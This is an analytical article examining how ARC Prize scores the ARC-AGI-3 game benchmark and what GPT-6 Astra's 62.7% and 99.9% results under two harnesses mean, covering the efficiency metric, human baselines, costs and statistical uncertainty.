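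The uncertainty matters most for comparisons of Astra's 62.7% with those older scores, because a more helpful prompt could explain part of the improvement, though probably not most of it. The invitation to take notes helped GPT-6 Luna in the artificial tasks, but only compared with a prompt that didn't mention carrying anything forward. The launch prompt did mention it, so the change to the September prompt was probably smaller. Running GPT-5.6 Sol again with the September prompt would test the effect directly.

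ARC Prize has continued to change the code. On 16 October it merged a fix for summary requests that ran out of tokens, written by Matt Mazur, who also reviewed the Astra announcement. The Standard harness drops old turns without summarizing them, so the fix affects only Provider Adapter scores.

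## How actions become a percentage

After a run, ARC Prize converts Astra's per-level action counts into a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), pronounced "ray".

### From one level to the whole benchmark

ARC Prize first scores each level by dividing the human baseline, which is the number of actions a typical successful tester needed, by the number the model used, and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the ratio is 0.5 and the level earns 25%. Without the squaring it would earn 50%, which *ARC-AGI-3* argues is too much credit for such inefficient play. Even using 10% more actions than the baseline lowers the score to 83%.

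A model that is faster than the baseline can earn more than 100% for the level, up to a cap. The technical report contradicts itself about how high the cap is. Its text gives a maximum of 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The current documentation, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, agrees with the text and gives a maximum level score of 1.15. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, checked this against public scorecards. They reproduced 1,296 level scores by squaring the ratio first and then applying the cap in force at the time. The formula is therefore:

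`level score = min(1.15, (human baseline / model's actions)²)`

A model reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. ARC Prize added the cap to stop a single lucky shortcut from distorting a game's score. Without it, a model that finished a level with a 20-action baseline in two actions would score 10,000% on that level.

An unfinished level earns nothing, however close the model came.

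ARC Prize scores each game by averaging its level scores, weighted by level number. Level five counts five times as much as level one, because the first level is a tutorial that a player can sometimes win by chance. The Public games have between six and ten levels. In a six-level game, the last level is worth 29% of the total and the first less than 5%.

If ARC Prize compared total actions for the whole game instead, long levels would outweigh short ones. In vc33, for example, people need about 50 actions for level six and fewer than five for level one, so a slightly wasteful route through level six would hide nearly everything about how the model played level one.

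The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. A model that finishes four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. Without this cap, it could earn 115% on each of the four and score 76.7%. *Witness* (2026), which uses the same metric for a different set of puzzle games, points out that fast play on one level can make up for slow play on another but never for an unsolved level.

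The benchmark score is the plain average of the game scores. In the Semi-Private set, each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 percentage points, regardless of how many levels it has.

### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 20, 30 and 40 actions. A model finishes the first four in 10, 16, 25 and 60 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
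|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 6.22. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 41.5%. The completion cap of 66.7% doesn't affect the score, because the model was too slow on levels three and four to reach it. If ARC Prize used the formula printed in its technical report, the score would be 43.8%.

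The model completed 80% of the levels, but its score was barely half that. Matching the human pace on level four would have added 20 points, and finishing level five at that pace would have added 33.

### What 62.7% and 99.9% can mean

Very different performances could produce Astra's 62.7% under the Standard harness, because RHAE isn't the share of games solved. A model could get that score by finishing every level of all 55 games with 26% more actions than the baseline, or come close by playing 34 or 35 games at the human pace and failing the first level of the rest. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't give the breakdown needed to distinguish these cases.

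Unfinished games seem to have been a large part of the problem. ARC Prize's announcement compares the speed of the two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both. If ARC Prize ran all 80 Public and Semi-Private games at all six reasoning efforts, there were 480 combinations. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter were so high that it must have solved nearly all of them, so it probably solved only a little over a third with the Standard harness. Its six Standard scores on the Semi-Private set average about 45%. A score can be higher than the share of games solved because a model gets credit for the levels it wins before it gets stuck.

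Astra must have finished every level of every game in the run that scored 99.9%, unless some hidden game has more than twenty levels. Missing only the last level of a ten-level game would have lowered the overall score by a third of a point, and this run was only a tenth of a point short of 100%.

A model could score 100% for a game without matching the human baseline on every level. In the five-level example, a model that earned 115% on each of the first four levels could take 47 actions on the last one, against a baseline of 40, and still score 100%. ARC Prize raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115% in April. In the same post, it wrote that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level, which was true only under the old cap.

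### The limit on actions

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline for a level. If the baseline is 10, the model gets 50 actions. Finishing on the last one gives a ratio of one fifth and a level score of 4%, so every completed level in an official run earns at least 4%. ARC Prize's documentation still has an example in which a model takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and earns 1%. The formula gives that result, but the limit would have ended the run at 50 actions.

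Restarting doesn't help a model save actions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a study of agents that write code to play these games, notes that the reset command itself counts as an action.

ARC Prize introduced the limit because a full test of a frontier model costs tens of thousands of dollars. It called the effect on scores negligible, since a model that slow would have earned almost nothing for the level anyway. This is true of the level where the model stops, but the model also can't play the later levels, which are worth more. If it runs out of actions on level two of the five-level game, it can score at most 6.7%, even if it was one move from finishing that level and would have played the rest well.

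The action limit is therefore hardest on a player who needs many actions to understand a game and then plays it efficiently. Human testers had a time limit instead. ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The action limit probably affected Astra more under the Standard harness, where rediscovering a forgotten rule uses up actions, but ARC Prize hasn't reported how many of Astra's runs reached the limit.

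### Why thinking is free

ARC Prize counts only the actions that reach the game, so a model can reason for several minutes, write thousands of words to itself or call a tool without adding to its total. ARC Prize wants to measure how much experience of a game a player needs before it can win, and it can count actions the same way for people and machines. It reports computing costs separately, on the other axis of its leaderboard chart.

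A model can take advantage of this by working through moves before making them. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) gave models a workspace where they could write a simulation of the game they were playing. In cd82, a painting game, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 used such a simulation to find a 13-action solution to one level before making a move there, then carried it out and won on the first attempt. The actions it tried in the simulation didn't count. Astra couldn't run code in either of its headline tests, but it could work through moves in its private reasoning.

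People can also think before they move, but the testers had reason to hurry. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and each game won brought a $5 bonus, so finishing a game quickly left more time to win others. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. A person in a hurry will often press a button to see what it does, which saves time but uses an action, while a model can spend longer thinking and use fewer actions. This probably makes the human baseline somewhat easier to beat than if testers had been paid to use as few actions as possible. The models weren't told to save actions either.

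### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize tested members of the general public in person at a centre in San Francisco and did not select them for skill at puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, of which 135 ended up in the benchmark. ARC Prize's post on the human data puts the number of participants at 458 and doesn't explain the difference.

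The 414 candidate games received 2,893 attempts, or about seven each, and the published games received between 10 and 54 each. The report's statement that exactly ten people tried each game therefore doesn't hold for every game in either group. Each person could play a game only once, so the baseline includes the moves people spent learning how it worked. ARC Prize left out sessions in which people clicked through games with little effort, and it didn't count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts.

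For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they used. The baseline is the middle player's action count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers is even. ARC Prize calls this the upper median. With four or five finishers, it is the third-best result.

Until 14 April 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player's result (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). ARC Prize changed it after finding a level where an early choice, made without enough information, could put the lowest action count out of reach, so one tester's lucky guess could set a standard that a good player could not meet. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the old and new baselines for 15 games that ARC Prize republished on the day of the change, and found that they rose by an average of 15.8% per game. A 15.8% higher baseline raises the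 score for the same number of actions on a level by up to 34%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of its scoring changes at only half a percentage point, for both people and AI. Astra was tested months later under the newer rules.

People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. The levels with the most weight can easily have the least reliable baselines, because few people may finish them. In sp80, one of the Public games, at least ten of the 12 testers finished level one, five finished level three and only two finished level six. The baseline for level six, which is worth 29% of the game, is therefore the slower of two results. The person who set it may have been much better than most of the testers, who never got that far, or may have wandered about before finding the solution by chance.

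In *momom2's shortform*, an online commenter objected that ARC Prize had chosen its metrics "to guarantee high human scores" and hadn't reported how the average person did. The second complaint is a fair criticism of the headline human score of 100%. But the method doesn't guarantee that people score well, because a tester who gets stuck earns zero for the remaining levels, just as a model does.

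### Astra against the median player

In the Provider Adapter run at max effort, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. Averaged over the levels, its action count was 51.7% below the baseline.

RHAE reflects little of this advantage because it caps scores. A level finished in half the baseline number of actions would earn 400% without the cap but earns 115% with it, and the whole game can't exceed 100%. In the *Tycho* experiments, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 both scored 100% on the Public set, although GPT-5.6 Sol needed 7,766 actions and Opus 5 needed 6,641. Han and colleagues report total actions alongside RHAE so that readers can see such differences.

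In its summary, ARC Prize wrote that Astra had beaten "the median tested human" on 96% of levels, but it actually compared Astra with the median person among those who finished each level. On the hardest levels, the median tested person didn't finish, so the summary understates Astra's lead over ordinary players. The summary also doesn't compare Astra with the best players. Lehmann and colleagues made that comparison for Opus 5 and found that it equalled or beat the best recorded human attempt in all 25 Public games. But their system was built for this benchmark and played games that anyone can study, whereas ARC Prize gave Astra a more general setup.

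Before launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep using more actions than people even after they learned to win. It now says that a frontier model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person. If that also holds under the Standard harness, Astra probably lost most of its points there on levels it never finished, rather than on levels it finished slowly.

### How can people score both 48% and 100%?

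In July, OpenAI used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester had scored 48%. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Both figures can be true because ARC Prize is counting the games that people can solve, while OpenAI is averaging testers' scores.

In the game sp80, for example, two of the 12 testers won, just enough for the game to count as solvable. Three others stopped after four or five levels, and the remaining seven finished at most two. Even if all 12 had earned the maximum for every level they completed, their average score would have been 35%.

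The same calculation for all 25 Public games, using ARC Prize's published completion figures, gives an upper limit of about two-thirds for the average tester. The real average is lower because about half the people who finish any level are slower than its baseline. OpenAI's 48% is plausible on these figures.

Lehmann and colleagues ranked several AI agents against the recorded human attempts at the Public games. An agent that scored 38.1% placed at roughly the 40th percentile of human players, and one that scored 50.2% placed at roughly the 58th. That puts the median human score somewhere in the 40s, close to OpenAI's figure.

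An ordinary person wouldn't score 100%, so Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean it was 37 points short of one. OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score is 15 points below Astra's score under the Standard harness, but this doesn't establish that Astra beat the average tester by that much. The estimate comes from the Public games and Astra's score from the Semi-Private ones, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder.

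## What the Provider Adapter changes

The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard harness mainly in two features, retained reasoning and compaction.

### How retained reasoning works

The Standard harness gives the model back only its visible replies. The adapter also puts the model's private reasoning back in its original place in the conversation, before the new grid.

ARC Prize calls this material "opaque" because its staff can't read it. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Compaction* describes two ways to pass it from one request to the next. The tester can send only the new message and the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers supply the rest. Or the tester's software can keep everything the API returned and send it back with each request, with OpenAI's storage switched off.

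OpenAI used the first method in its July experiment. The second is designed to work with zero-data-retention agreements, so ARC Prize could in principle keep Astra's reasoning between turns without having OpenAI store the hidden games. ARC Prize didn't specify in its announcement which method it used.

### How compaction works

The grids already fill a conversation quickly, and retained reasoning adds more text, so the adapter also needs a way to shorten the conversation. With OpenAI's API, the tester sets a token limit. When a conversation passes that limit, OpenAI's server replaces older material in the model's context with a shorter, encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". The tester's software can then omit everything before that item from later requests.

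People outside OpenAI can't read the item to check what it kept. The Standard harness is easier to inspect in this respect, because anything the model carries forward is in its visible notes.

The adapter can't work identically for every company. UK AISI's *Compaction*, documentation for a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as having compaction built into their APIs. For other companies, the tool falls back on having a model summarize the conversation. In Lencevicius's Provider Adapter runs with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the harness requested such a summary whenever the conversation reached 175,000 tokens, about once every six actions. The longest of the 132 summaries had 3,073 tokens, which is fewer than the number of cells in a single grid.

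### One discovery under both harnesses

In the earlier example of the yellow button and the blue bar, suppose that by turn five the model has privately worked out that the button shortens the bar by one cell, that the bar has to fit a grey gap, and that clicking the bar itself does nothing. In its visible reply, it clicks the button and writes only "button shortens bar".

| Point in the game | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
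|---|---|---|
| Turn six | The model has its note about the button, but must work out the other two facts again. | The model has all three conclusions. |
| After the conversation passes its limit | The turn-five reply is gone. The model still has the note only if it copied it into a later reply. | The original reasoning may be gone. The model still has the conclusions that compaction kept. |
| Level five, where the bar returns | The model needs an unbroken series of copied notes. | The model needs the conclusions to have survived every compaction so far. |

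On turn six, a model under the Standard harness can still infer from the old grids that clicking the bar changed nothing. Once those grids are gone, it may waste an action repeating the click.

The adapter can lose that fact too, since compaction has to leave something out. But compaction happens only when the conversation is nearly full, and by then the model has more evidence of which details matter. Under the Standard harness, the model must decide on every turn what to write down, often before it knows what the level is about.

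Like written notes, retained reasoning and compaction can also carry a wrong conclusion forward.

### No game strategies and no code

Lencevicius ran both harnesses from ARC Prize's public repository and described how they differ. The adapter returns the model's reasoning in the provider's own conversation format and summarizes old turns instead of dropping them. It also omits the sentence inviting the model to write down information to remember, so its prompt contains slightly less advice than the Standard one. None of these changes gives the model a strategy, explains a game or provides a tool.

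His adapter runs used Gemini, so they don't confirm every detail of the OpenAI version. ARC Prize also requires a model's configuration to declare any tools, and the announcement describes only reasoning and compaction for Astra.

ARC Prize's separate test of Astra in PRO-LONG shows what a more powerful harness adds. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, which was built at Duke University and records a whole game in a text file. After every action, it adds the action number, the level, the model's summarized plan, the action and the resulting board. It never shortens this log, which exceeded 320,000 lines in some runs of the game g50t. The model searches the log with text commands or Python programs it writes.

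A model can therefore look up a detail that seemed unimportant when it first appeared. With compaction, a detail omitted from the shorter version may be lost unless the model can observe it again in the game.

A model can also use code to do some of its planning. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. Under PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game and used it to search for routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% for a similar coding agent without the log.

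Fox and colleagues also varied the tools available to GPT-5.5 on the Public set, with a limit of 500 actions per game:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Coding tools, no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all standard tools | 41.2% |

A complete record was of limited use when the model could only read it. The largest single improvement came from Python, which lets the model analyze the record and test ideas outside the game. The adapter has no comparable tool, so Astra had to do all of this work in its reasoning.

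In its longer PRO-LONG runs, Astra built small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize didn't give a score for these runs in its announcement and noted that the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. The foundation also supported PRO-LONG by giving the Duke researchers computing resources and credits.

### OpenAI's July experiment

Before ARC Prize introduced the adapter, OpenAI tested the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, on GPT-5.6 Sol. At max effort on the 25 Public games, Sol scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's official harness and 38.3% with the two features. With them, it also produced about one sixth as many output tokens and finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past level one.

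The lower token use supports OpenAI's explanation of the higher score. Output tokens include private reasoning, and OpenAI saw that Sol reasoned for less time before each action once it could use its earlier conclusions.

OpenAI retains its models' reasoning during training and does the same in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Some of Sol's difficulty with the official harness may therefore have come from conditions that differed from its training. A model trained to rely on written notes might have had less difficulty.

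OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an interest in the outcome. ARC Prize later tested Astra on hidden games and found a large improvement from the same features, so Sol's gain was probably not specific to the Public set or to OpenAI's testing.

Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with leaderboard scores, which come from the Semi-Private set. The Decoder reported that it beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Opus 5, but the Opus 5 figure is a Semi-Private score. Han and colleagues used ARC Prize's published results for individual games to calculate a Public score for Opus 5 of 40.68% under the official harness at high effort, slightly above Sol's score with both features. Sol's own score roughly tripled from 13.3%. Measuring from its 7.8% on the leaderboard would incorrectly make the gain look almost fivefold.

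### Which feature matters more?

OpenAI turned on retained reasoning, then compaction, and wrote that each improved Sol's play. It published a score only for the two together, so its published results don't show how much each contributed.

In one step of their own tests, Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a continuous conversation with OpenAI's compaction, and its Public score rose from 51.66% to 65.82%. They had already replaced text grids with images and raised the limits on actions and time. The continuous conversation may also have retained Sol's reasoning, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of compaction alone.

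Lencevicius came closer by changing the harness in stages. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four Public games with each of four setups:

| Setup | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summaries with notes | Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summaries without notes | Summarized | No | No | 36.3% |
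| Provider Adapter | Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summaries and the invitation to take notes together closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, even though the model never saw its old reasoning. ARC Prize could offer that setup to every company's models. If Astra responded the same way, much of its improvement might not require OpenAI's own features.

But the evidence for this is thin. Each score in the average comes from one run, and runs varied widely. In the game ft09, Gemini scored 71.4% in one attempt with summaries and no notes, and 18.1% in another. The table uses the second attempt, and on that basis returning the model's reasoning explains 57% of the whole gap. Using the first attempt would lower the share to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games where the adapter already led by at least 20 points in ARC Prize's published runs.

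A single percentage for each feature could be misleading because the effect varies by game. In sb26, summaries alone raised Gemini's score from 5.4% to 100%, so retained reasoning couldn't improve it further. In r11l, Gemini finished only two of the six levels under every setup, including the adapter, apparently because it failed to understand something about the game that better memory couldn't fix.

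ARC Prize's published Gemini runs on all 25 Public games suggest that the adapter helps most later in a game. Gemini completed 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached under the Standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the adapter. From level four onwards, it completed 15 of 26 under the Standard harness and 63 of 75 with the adapter. A growing need for memory would produce this pattern, but later levels are also harder, and a run ends at the first level it fails, so these figures largely reflect where each run stopped.

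Gemini won nine of the 25 games with the adapter and none under the Standard harness. With the same features, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%, so the features don't guarantee a near-perfect score. The model still has to discover the rules and plan well.

### From a ban on harnesses to two official setups

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning additional software built around a model, not ARC Prize's own minimal program. The testing policy at the time also ruled out hand-made tools and settings tailored to a particular model. Results from more elaborate systems went on a separate community leaderboard, where developers reported their own scores.

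ARC Prize wanted to stop developers from putting their own knowledge of the games into the system and presenting the result as the model's intelligence. A harness could contain strategies for known games, or tools chosen for this type of puzzle. This concern applies less clearly to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI provides for long tasks generally. OpenAI's documentation illustrates compaction with a coding task.

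The technical report had predicted that the best general ideas from external harnesses would end up behind companies' APIs. Its example was chain-of-thought, the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps, which began outside the models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Compaction also fits the prediction, since developers can now turn it on instead of building it themselves.

ARC Prize first responded to OpenAI's July results by defending a standard approach without provider-specific settings. According to The Decoder, Chollet then allowed an exception for general settings that companies had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that were "available to all API users". He objected to harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but considered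 this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

It is easy to check whether a feature is available to every customer but harder to establish its purpose, because a company could design a broadly useful setting while paying close attention to its effect on a benchmark. Chollet's rule excludes a list of game strategies, but it can't resolve every such case.

ARC Prize adopted the distinction in September, and its testing policy now describes the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter as two evaluation conditions. The policy says ARC Prize "may" report results for both, separately and with clear labels, while the Astra announcement commits it to reporting both on the leaderboard from then on. The *Results* page still gives GPT-6 a single ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.95% without naming a harness.

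### Faster games with fewer tokens

ARC Prize also found that, across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens in total.

Counting only these pairs avoids misleading comparisons between a finished game and one that stopped early. But it also excludes every game that Astra failed under the Standard harness, and the adapter raised its score most on those games. Settings at which Astra solved few games under the Standard harness contribute few pairs.

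The savings on the missing games could be larger or smaller. A failed run might take hours and use many tokens as the model rediscovers the same rule, or it might end quickly because the model reaches the action limit on an early level. The published averages cover only games that Astra could win either way, so they can't be generalized to the whole benchmark.

ARC Prize calculated the speed difference from total elapsed time, so slow games influence it more than quick ones. Elapsed time can also depend on how busy a company's servers are. Still, Lencevicius found that Gemini also responded faster with the adapter. Its median response time ranged from 51 to 176 seconds across his four games under the Standard harness, and from 9 to 32 seconds with the adapter.

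Astra's 49% reduction can't be compared directly with Sol's sixfold reduction, because OpenAI counted only output tokens, while ARC Prize's total also includes input. Most of that input consists of grids that the model needs under either harness, so Astra's reasoning could have shrunk by much more than half without reducing the total by the same proportion.

The comparison leaves out failed games, but total costs include them, so they provide a rough check. Across all six effort settings on the Semi-Private set, Astra's Standard runs cost about $240,000 and its adapter runs cost about $118,000, also about half. Costs don't measure token use directly, because prices per token vary.

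## How twelve results became one reported score

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the Semi-Private set twelve times, once at each of six reasoning efforts under each harness. ARC Prize published every score and cost in its announcement:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |
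| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the highest of six results. The first comes from max effort and the second from high effort, so the 37.2-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The scores with the two harnesses are 62.7% and 98.6% at max effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort.

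ARC Prize accurately describes the change from 62.7% to 99.9% as an increase in Astra's "best observed score". Across all six effort settings, Astra averaged 44.7% under the Standard harness and 98.3% with the adapter, a gap of almost 54 points. The best scores differ by only about 37 points, so they understate how much the harness mattered at most settings, although few people would choose low effort for a hard game.

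In its testing policy, ARC Prize says it often tests a model at several effort levels, but it doesn't specify which result becomes the headline score. It does promise to explain any level it leaves out. For example, ARC Prize gave no ARC-AGI-2 score for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at max effort because the company's API kept timing out. Astra's table has no gaps, so readers can see all the results ARC Prize chose from.

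### Why did more reasoning cost less?

Each increase in effort, from low to max, raised Astra's Standard score by less than the one before: 21.1 points, then 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4. In its guide to the leaderboard, ARC Prize says that scores usually level off as models spend longer thinking.

The costs are more surprising, because max was the cheapest Standard run as well as the best. It cost little more than half as much as the run with no reasoning, although a model that thinks more would normally cost more to run because reasoning tokens cost money. With the adapter, the cost fell at every step, from $23,457 at none to $17,332 at max.

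ARC Prize doesn't explain this in its announcement, but the way it runs the games suggests a reason. Each action requires resending much of the earlier conversation. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A full conversation under the Standard harness is 175,000 characters. At about one token per character, it would cost $1.75 to send at the full input price. That would also buy 35,000 tokens of reasoning, so Astra could reason at length about one move and still save money if doing so avoided a single extra move. OpenAI's discount for repeated input reduces the saving.

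The adapter runs are better evidence for this explanation because Astra finished almost everything at all six efforts, so the runs covered nearly the same levels. Under the Standard harness, a run can also cost less because the model gets stuck early and ARC Prize stops the game. This may be why low effort, which had the worst score of all, cost about $10,000 less than medium. ARC Prize would have to publish the number of actions in each run to confirm the explanation.

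### Why did no reasoning beat a little?

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none and 17.5% at low. ARC Prize doesn't explain this either. One possibility is that a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness shows it again on later turns. At low effort, some of that work would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. At higher efforts the model also loses its private reasoning, but it can reason enough to work everything out again.

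The adapter results fit this idea. When the harness kept Astra's private reasoning, Astra scored 98.0% at low effort and 96.7% with reasoning turned off. But the margin is small, and a technical fault or an unlucky run could also have lowered the Standard score at low effort. ARC Prize marks unfinished games as incorrect when a model can't complete the test, so a fault could look like a failure to solve them. If replays of the Public games cover both settings, readers could check whether Astra wrote longer notes with reasoning turned off.

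TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than under the Standard harness at max effort, and concluded that the software around the model had mattered more than the reasoning setting. The table supports that conclusion for these games, although a model with reasoning set to "none" can still work through a problem in its visible replies.

The same row may also show which adapter feature helped. If "none" switches private reasoning off completely, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, so most of the 61.5-point gap at that setting would have to come from how the two harnesses handle old turns.

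### One run at each setting

Under ARC Prize's rule, "a single run is used, we do not average scores across runs." Astra's six effort levels are different settings, so they don't count as repeats of one test. ARC Prize has not published a second run at any of them.

A second run would almost certainly give a different score. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and one different move early in a game can change the rest of it. In Lencevicius's tests, Gemini's scores on two attempts at ft09 with the same setup differed by 53 points. A swing that large in one of the 55 hidden games would move the benchmark score by about one point. If every game typically varied by 25 points from run to run, and the games varied independently, the overall score would vary by about 3.4 points. Nobody outside ARC Prize can tell whether Astra's scores vary that much.

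Cost is an obvious reason for the rule, since repeating the two headline runs once would have cost about $45,000 at retail prices. But ARC Prize spent about eight times that on the full table, which would have paid for almost eight runs of each headline setup. It used the money to measure how Astra's score changes with effort rather than how much it varies by chance. That seems reasonable for a new model, since ARC Prize couldn't have known in advance which effort setting would score best, but a few repeats of the winning settings would still have helped.

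### What picking the highest score does

A run's score depends on both how well the model plays at that setting and luck. A tester who picks the highest of several scores tends to pick a lucky run, so the chosen score is, on average, higher than a repeat at the same setting would get.

If all six effort settings were equally good and luck typically moved a run's score by two points, the best of the six scores would be about 2.5 points too high on average. The effect shrinks if one setting is much better than the rest, because it would score highest even without good luck.

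With the adapter, the effort levels may well have been about equally good. Astra's six scores are within 3.2 points of each other and follow no clear order above low effort. Failing one whole game would lower the score by 1.8 points, so high effort's 1.3-point lead over max is worth less than one game. Astra's usual score with the adapter could easily be around 98%, with 99.9% an unusually good result. A repeat at high effort could beat 99.9% by only 0.1 points but could fall short of it by much more.

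Luck probably had less influence on which Standard run came first. At none, low and medium effort, Astra scored at least 24 points below its best, so only high, xhigh and max could plausibly have come first. Scores also rose with each step from low to max. If effort made no difference, five runs would fall in that order only once in 120 times. This is good evidence that more effort helps, but not that max is better than xhigh.

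Six attempts also give Astra an advantage over models that ARC Prize tested less thoroughly. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model scored 30.16% at high effort, the only setting tested because the testing window was short. It might have done better at another setting. Astra's high-effort score of 54.8% is therefore a fairer comparison than its 62.7%, although two companies can mean different things by "high".

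Forlini asked two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, about companies that rerun tests under different conditions to get a higher score, a practice sometimes called "benchmaxxing". Taking the best score from six effort levels has the same statistical effect. Here, though, ARC Prize also published the five lower scores under each harness, while OpenAI published only the top one, with a general note that its scores are the maximum at any effort level.

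### How far could 55 games mislead?

Even if luck didn't affect how Astra played, its score would depend on which games ARC Prize happened to build. The standard error measures how much an average typically varies from one sample to another. Outsiders can't calculate it exactly because ARC Prize hasn't published Astra's scores on individual hidden games, but they can work out its largest possible value.

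Because every game scores between 0 and 100%, the scores are most spread out, for a given average, when every game is either a complete failure or a perfect success. With an average of 62.7%, the calculation is:

`largest standard error = √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) ≈ 0.065`

The standard error is therefore at most about 6.5 percentage points. This limit also covers random variation in Astra's play, if that variation is independent from game to game. It would not be independent if an API fault spoiled many games at once.

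The true standard error is probably below the upper limit, because Astra must have earned partial credit on some games. For example, if its game scores were spread evenly between 25% and 100%, the standard error would be 2.9 points. But the all-or-nothing pattern that ARC Prize sees in frontier models would bring it closer to the upper limit. At that limit, the usual range of two standard errors either side of the reported score would be about 50% to 76%.

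This margin describes the uncertainty about how Astra would score on other games that ARC Prize might have made in the same way, not about its score on these 55. It doesn't apply to other kinds of task, because the games aren't a random sample of the things people can learn to do.

#### 62.7% against 59.3%

The 3.4-point gap between max and xhigh is slightly less than the points available in two games. Both runs used the same 55 games, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. The right way to compare them is therefore to subtract one score from the other for each game and see how much those differences vary, not to check whether 6.5-point margins around the two overall scores overlap.

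If Astra won two more games at max than at xhigh and did equally well on all the others, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. If it instead won 12 games only at max and 10 others only at xhigh, the overall difference would be almost the same, but its standard error would be about 8.5 points. Neither result would show that max is really better. ARC Prize has the scores needed for this calculation and could publish them without revealing the games, for instance in random order.

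#### 62.7% against 99.9%

The 37.2-point gap, which equals the full score on more than 20 games, is too large to be due to luck. Astra earned nearly full marks on every game in its best adapter run, so the difference on each game is almost exactly the points it lost under the Standard harness. The standard error of the difference is therefore also at most about 6.5 points, less than a fifth of the gap.

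Picking the best run doesn't explain the gap either, because the worst of the six adapter scores is 34 points above the best of the six Standard scores. At every effort level, the adapter score was at least 35.9 points higher than the Standard score.

The 99.9% is itself uncertain, because a model that wins 55 games out of 55 might still fail occasionally. A model that fails one game in 20 would have about a 6% chance of winning all 55. Astra lost between 1.4 and 3.3 points in each of its other five adapter runs, which suggests that it does make occasional mistakes.

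### What happened to the $10,000 limit?

Under ARC Prize's policy, "no single semi-private evaluation run can exceed" $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit, costing between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

ARC Prize doesn't appear to have changed the rule or made an exception. By 23 November it had revised the policy to describe both harnesses and refer readers to the Astra announcement, but it had kept the limit. In June, ARC Prize wrote on its leaderboard page that it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. By September it had added descriptions of the two harnesses to that page and left the sentence unchanged.

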